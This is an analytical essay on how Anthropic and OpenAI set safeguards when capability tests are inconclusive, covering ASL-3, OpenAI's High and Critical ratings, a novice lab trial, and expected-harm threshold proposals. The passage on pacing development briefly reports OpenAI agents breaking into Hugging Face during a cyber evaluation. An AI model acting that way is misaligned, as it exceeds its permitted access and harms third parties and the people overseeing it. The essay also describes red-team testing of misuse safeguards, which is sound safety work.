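AI developers have to choose safeguards using tests that miss some dangers and go out of date. The largest developers have written rules for this based on capability thresholds, which define what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in its Preparedness Framework.

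Tests often give no clear answer, and in 2025 Anthropic required more protection in such cases. It grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 as the next step up. It required ASL-3 for any model that had reached a threshold and for any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below one.

### Safeguards added before the evidence was conclusive

Anthropic first used ASL-3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, and explained why in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below this threshold for ASL-2. But that model had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic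 expected later models to come near the threshold soon. It therefore decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if tests had not shown they were necessary.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic still did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule this out, so it applied ASL-3. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

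Anthropic had already planned the safeguards, so testing Opus 4 could lead it to keep them, cancel them or conclude that the model needed ASL-4. Anthropic ruled out that need. The earlier results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have changed the decision more than the Opus 4 results did.

ASL-3 includes AI classifiers that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. It also includes more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to need moderate extra computing power and to block some legitimate requests, so it allowed exemptions for vetted customers. It said it started early to have the protections ready before they became essential and to improve them through use. It also said it might turn them off if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A partly reversible precaution,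 like the flood barrier with a resale value, is easier to justify while evidence is still coming in.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer. It believed its earlier models were already close to High in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed test results. The new model did no better than earlier ones on 350 questions about virology experiments, and it scored below the median expert on 108 questions about laboratory protocols. On ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that its errors could set semi-experienced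 people back by months.

OpenAI treated the model as High although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. It reasoned that each recent improvement might look minor, but several together could move a model past the threshold. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it could miss this. The safeguards included refusals and systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been deeply irresponsible to release the model without comprehensive protections. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 as High, also without definitive evidence.

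In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold but expected models to cross it soon. It also judged the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards included automated monitoring and special access rules for advanced capabilities. Fortune also quoted a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High, which makes the evidence sound stronger than the company's own account did. In March, OpenAI extended High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

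In these three cases, the developers acted because their models might be dangerous, without proof that they were. This minimises expected loss if the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm they might prevent. But the companies did not give numbers for the probability that each model was dangerous or for the burden of the safeguards, so outsiders can't check whether they made the best choices.

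### A suspicion that further testing confirmed

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that it believed Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, meaning that the model, if suitably equipped, could discover new weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

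In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published between the two announcements, OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for greater caution. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. OpenAI gave both this actual break-in and the tests of what Astra could do as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment during training, so it is hard to say how much the tests alone would have changed.

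Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards may misclassify legitimate work as misuse and slow, pause or stop it, even if the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task sent through OpenAI's API will stop.

### Cases in which developers ruled a danger out

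Evaluation results have also led to lighter safeguards. Anthropic had released its two previous models under ASL-3, but in October 2025 it released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 reports that it tested at about the level of Claude Sonnet 4, an ASL-2 model. It scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of five biology evaluations. It scored higher than Sonnet 4 on one virology task (0.76 against 0.60) and lower on another (0.17 against 0.58). Anthropic concluded that the overall results ruled out a need for ASL-3.

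Anthropic used only automated tests for this decision, without expert testers or trials of how much the model helps people. Weaker evidence can be enough when a model is less likely to be dangerous before testing. In the earlier example of a safeguard that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, the chance of danger was still too high to drop the safeguard after a negative result from the weaker test. If the chance had started at 10% instead of 30%, the same result would have lowered it to 3.4%, and the developer could have dropped the safeguard.

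Anthropic compared Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, so any mistake about Sonnet 4 would carry over to Haiku 4.5. Because Anthropic was choosing a safeguard level for a new model, the case does not show that it would remove safeguards from a model already in use.

A developer can also add safeguards for one danger while ruling out a worse one. By 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help for people with basic technical backgrounds, and CB-2 covers help for more capable groups seeking weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic kept its precautionary CB-1 treatment for Claude Opus 4.7 but found that the model had not crossed CB-2.

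Anterola and colleagues also quote Anthropic's doubts about both definitions. Eleven months after first applying ASL-3, the company still found it hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It added that many models already gave the kind of help CB-2 describes if the definition is read literally, but that this reading did not match the risks its policy was about, so it would probably revise the wording. More testing can't settle whether a model passes a threshold if the threshold's meaning is unclear.

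### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Most of these tests measure what a model can do, but the biology thresholds concern how much it helps a person. Hong and colleagues measured this directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without.

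These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is consistent with AI nearly tripling novices' chance of finishing or greatly reducing it. If AI doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time.

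Hong and colleagues also pooled the separate tasks, which gave them more successes to analyse. They estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In terms of ratios, 1.4 is halfway between no effect and a doubling, so the estimate fits both about equally well.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that AI doubles novices' success, and would drop a safeguard if it were sure that AI didn't. With the costs used above, it should drop the safeguard only if that chance falls below 5%. The completion counts are about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles success, so they would lower the chance to about 14%. The pooled estimate would leave it near 30%, so the developer should keep the safeguard whichever result it uses.

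If the safeguard's cost rose to 20, the trial's completion counts alone would justify dropping it, but the pooled estimate would not. The trial tested only novices using mid-2025 models, so it provides little evidence about later models or more skilled users. OpenAI's experts expected ChatGPT agent to help people with laboratory experience more than novices.

### How fixed thresholds respond to uncertainty

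In the company cases, the results changed both the estimated level of danger and its uncertainty, so we can't tell from them what a narrower estimate does by itself, but a calculation can isolate that effect. Suppose the threshold is at 10 on a capability scale, and the developer's belief about the model's capability follows a bell curve. Using a safeguard means losing 5 units of value, but it prevents a loss of 100 if the model is above the threshold. One developer uses the safeguard if the chance that the model is above the threshold is at least 5%, while another uses it only if that chance is above 95%.

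| Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of being above the threshold | Safeguard unless danger is ruled out | Safeguard only once danger is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 16% | Yes | No |
| 8 | 1 | 2% | No | No |
| 12 | 2 | 84% | Yes | No |
| 12 | 1 | 98% | Yes | Yes |

A narrower estimate with the same mean can lead the developer that has to rule danger out to remove the safeguard, but never to add it. The reverse is true for the developer that waits for proof of danger. The first developer minimises expected cost here, because its cut-off of 5% equals the safeguard's cost divided by the loss. Anthropic and OpenAI's approach in the cases above is closer to the first developer's.

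However, the best cut-off depends on the cost of the safeguard. A safeguard that cost 40 would be worth using only if the chance of danger were above 40%. A developer that still used it whenever danger couldn't be ruled out would, in the first row of the table, accept a cost of 40 to avoid an expected loss of 16. Astra's safeguards may disrupt more legitimate work than the narrow filters on Opus 4. If so, it would take a higher probability of danger or a larger possible loss to justify them. Critical capability does imply a larger loss than High, which is one argument for having more than one threshold.

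A single threshold also doesn't account for how far above it a model might be. If a safeguard costs 5 and a developer uses it only when the chance of a loss is at least 5%, the developer will skip it for a 4% chance of losing 1,000, even though avoiding that risk is worth up to 40. The developer will also use it for a 10% chance of losing 20, when avoiding that risk is worth only 2. A developer with a fixed threshold can therefore respond to uncertainty in the right direction only by setting the required level of proof according to the stakes.

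### Thresholds based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for all companies, so that outsiders could compare and audit them. Currently, OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by additional expected harm at a severe scale, so a model could cross one without crossing the other. Anthropic had no cyber threshold after February 2026.

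For misuse, the proposal starts from expected harm per year:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm due to AI is this figure with the AI model minus the figure without it. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how people can access the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public programming interface, lower if only vetted users can, and possibly higher if the developer publishes the model's weights.

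Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks. They use the $1 billion damage figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risk as a reference point. To bring the added harm below that figure, restrictions would have to reduce harmful exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The researchers stress that these numbers are illustrative and depend on their assumptions, including a starting figure of $500 billion for current cybercrime that could be five times too high or half the true amount. The estimates also leave out the benefits to defenders. But even if defenders used AI to cancel the extra harm from low-skilled attackers, about $18 billion of the added harm would remain.

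This approach is closer to the theory than a capability threshold because it includes severity and access as well as ability. But it compares harm with a fixed ceiling instead of with the cost of restricting the model. It also multiplies separate best estimates, which, as in the dam example, understates expected harm if the quantities tend to be high together. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version should include these dependencies and carry the uncertainty through the calculation.

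The lowest proposed cyber threshold applies when a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network using at most 100 million tokens, regardless of the dollar figures. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, but Mythos Preview triggered no rule in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Under the proposal, both models would have needed stronger safeguards.

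Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. But with the type of interval they chose, a single successful attempt is enough to cross this threshold. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing it in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. They rightly insist on fixing the number of attempts in advance, since a developer could otherwise avoid the threshold by testing less.

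The proposed minimum is also less cautious than OpenAI was in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex failed all ten attempts, so it would not have crossed the shared threshold. But ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, which fits OpenAI's view that it could not rule out danger. The proposal lets companies be stricter than the minimum.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to set a number for biology. They divide an attack into stages, from choosing an agent to releasing it, and point out that language models help mostly with information, while several stages depend on physical skill. If people already succeed at a stage half the time, perfect help with that stage can at most double their chance of completing the whole attack. Estimating the effect requires evidence on every stage, and tests for the later stages are the least developed.

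### A safety case for the safeguards themselves

A developer that decides a model needs safeguards must also judge how strong they should be. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep expected harm below a chosen limit. The developer first pays skilled testers to get harmful answers past the safeguards and measures how long this takes. It then estimates how many people would still succeed in causing harm if they had to spend that extra time.

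For a given kind of attack, expected yearly harm is

R = a·D·∫p(t)f(t)dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a success, p(t) the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time people are willing to spend. The model's contribution is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model.

Suppose people make ten attempts a year and spend an average of six months on each, and each success causes 100 units of damage. Each month of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without the AI model, and 1 point with a model that has no safeguards. Expected yearly harm is then 6 units without the model and 60 with it. If safeguards make everything take six times as long, harm with the model falls to 10, which is 4 more than without the model.

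Clymer and colleagues want every step to err on the side of caution, including by using testers who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for. Suppose the developer's limit for added harm is 4, and the testers are slowed down only three times. The developer would estimate the added harm at 14 and strengthen the safeguards. But if real novices would be slowed down eight times, the model adds only 1.5. An extra safeguard costing 5 a year would then cost more than the harm it could prevent.

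The errors in cautious estimates also multiply. If a developer sets the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success each 50% too high, it overestimates expected harm by a factor of 3.4. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Some overestimation is reasonable when missing a danger would be far worse than a false alarm. But the developer can account for this difference once, when it weighs the two mistakes, instead of also inflating every number in the estimate.

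The developer in this example continues testing after release and has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access once it finds that risk is on course to exceed the limit. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a new technique defeated every safeguard, but risk took three months to reach the limit because novices need a long time to carry out this kind of attack. A month would be too long to respond to attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, which they leave for later work.
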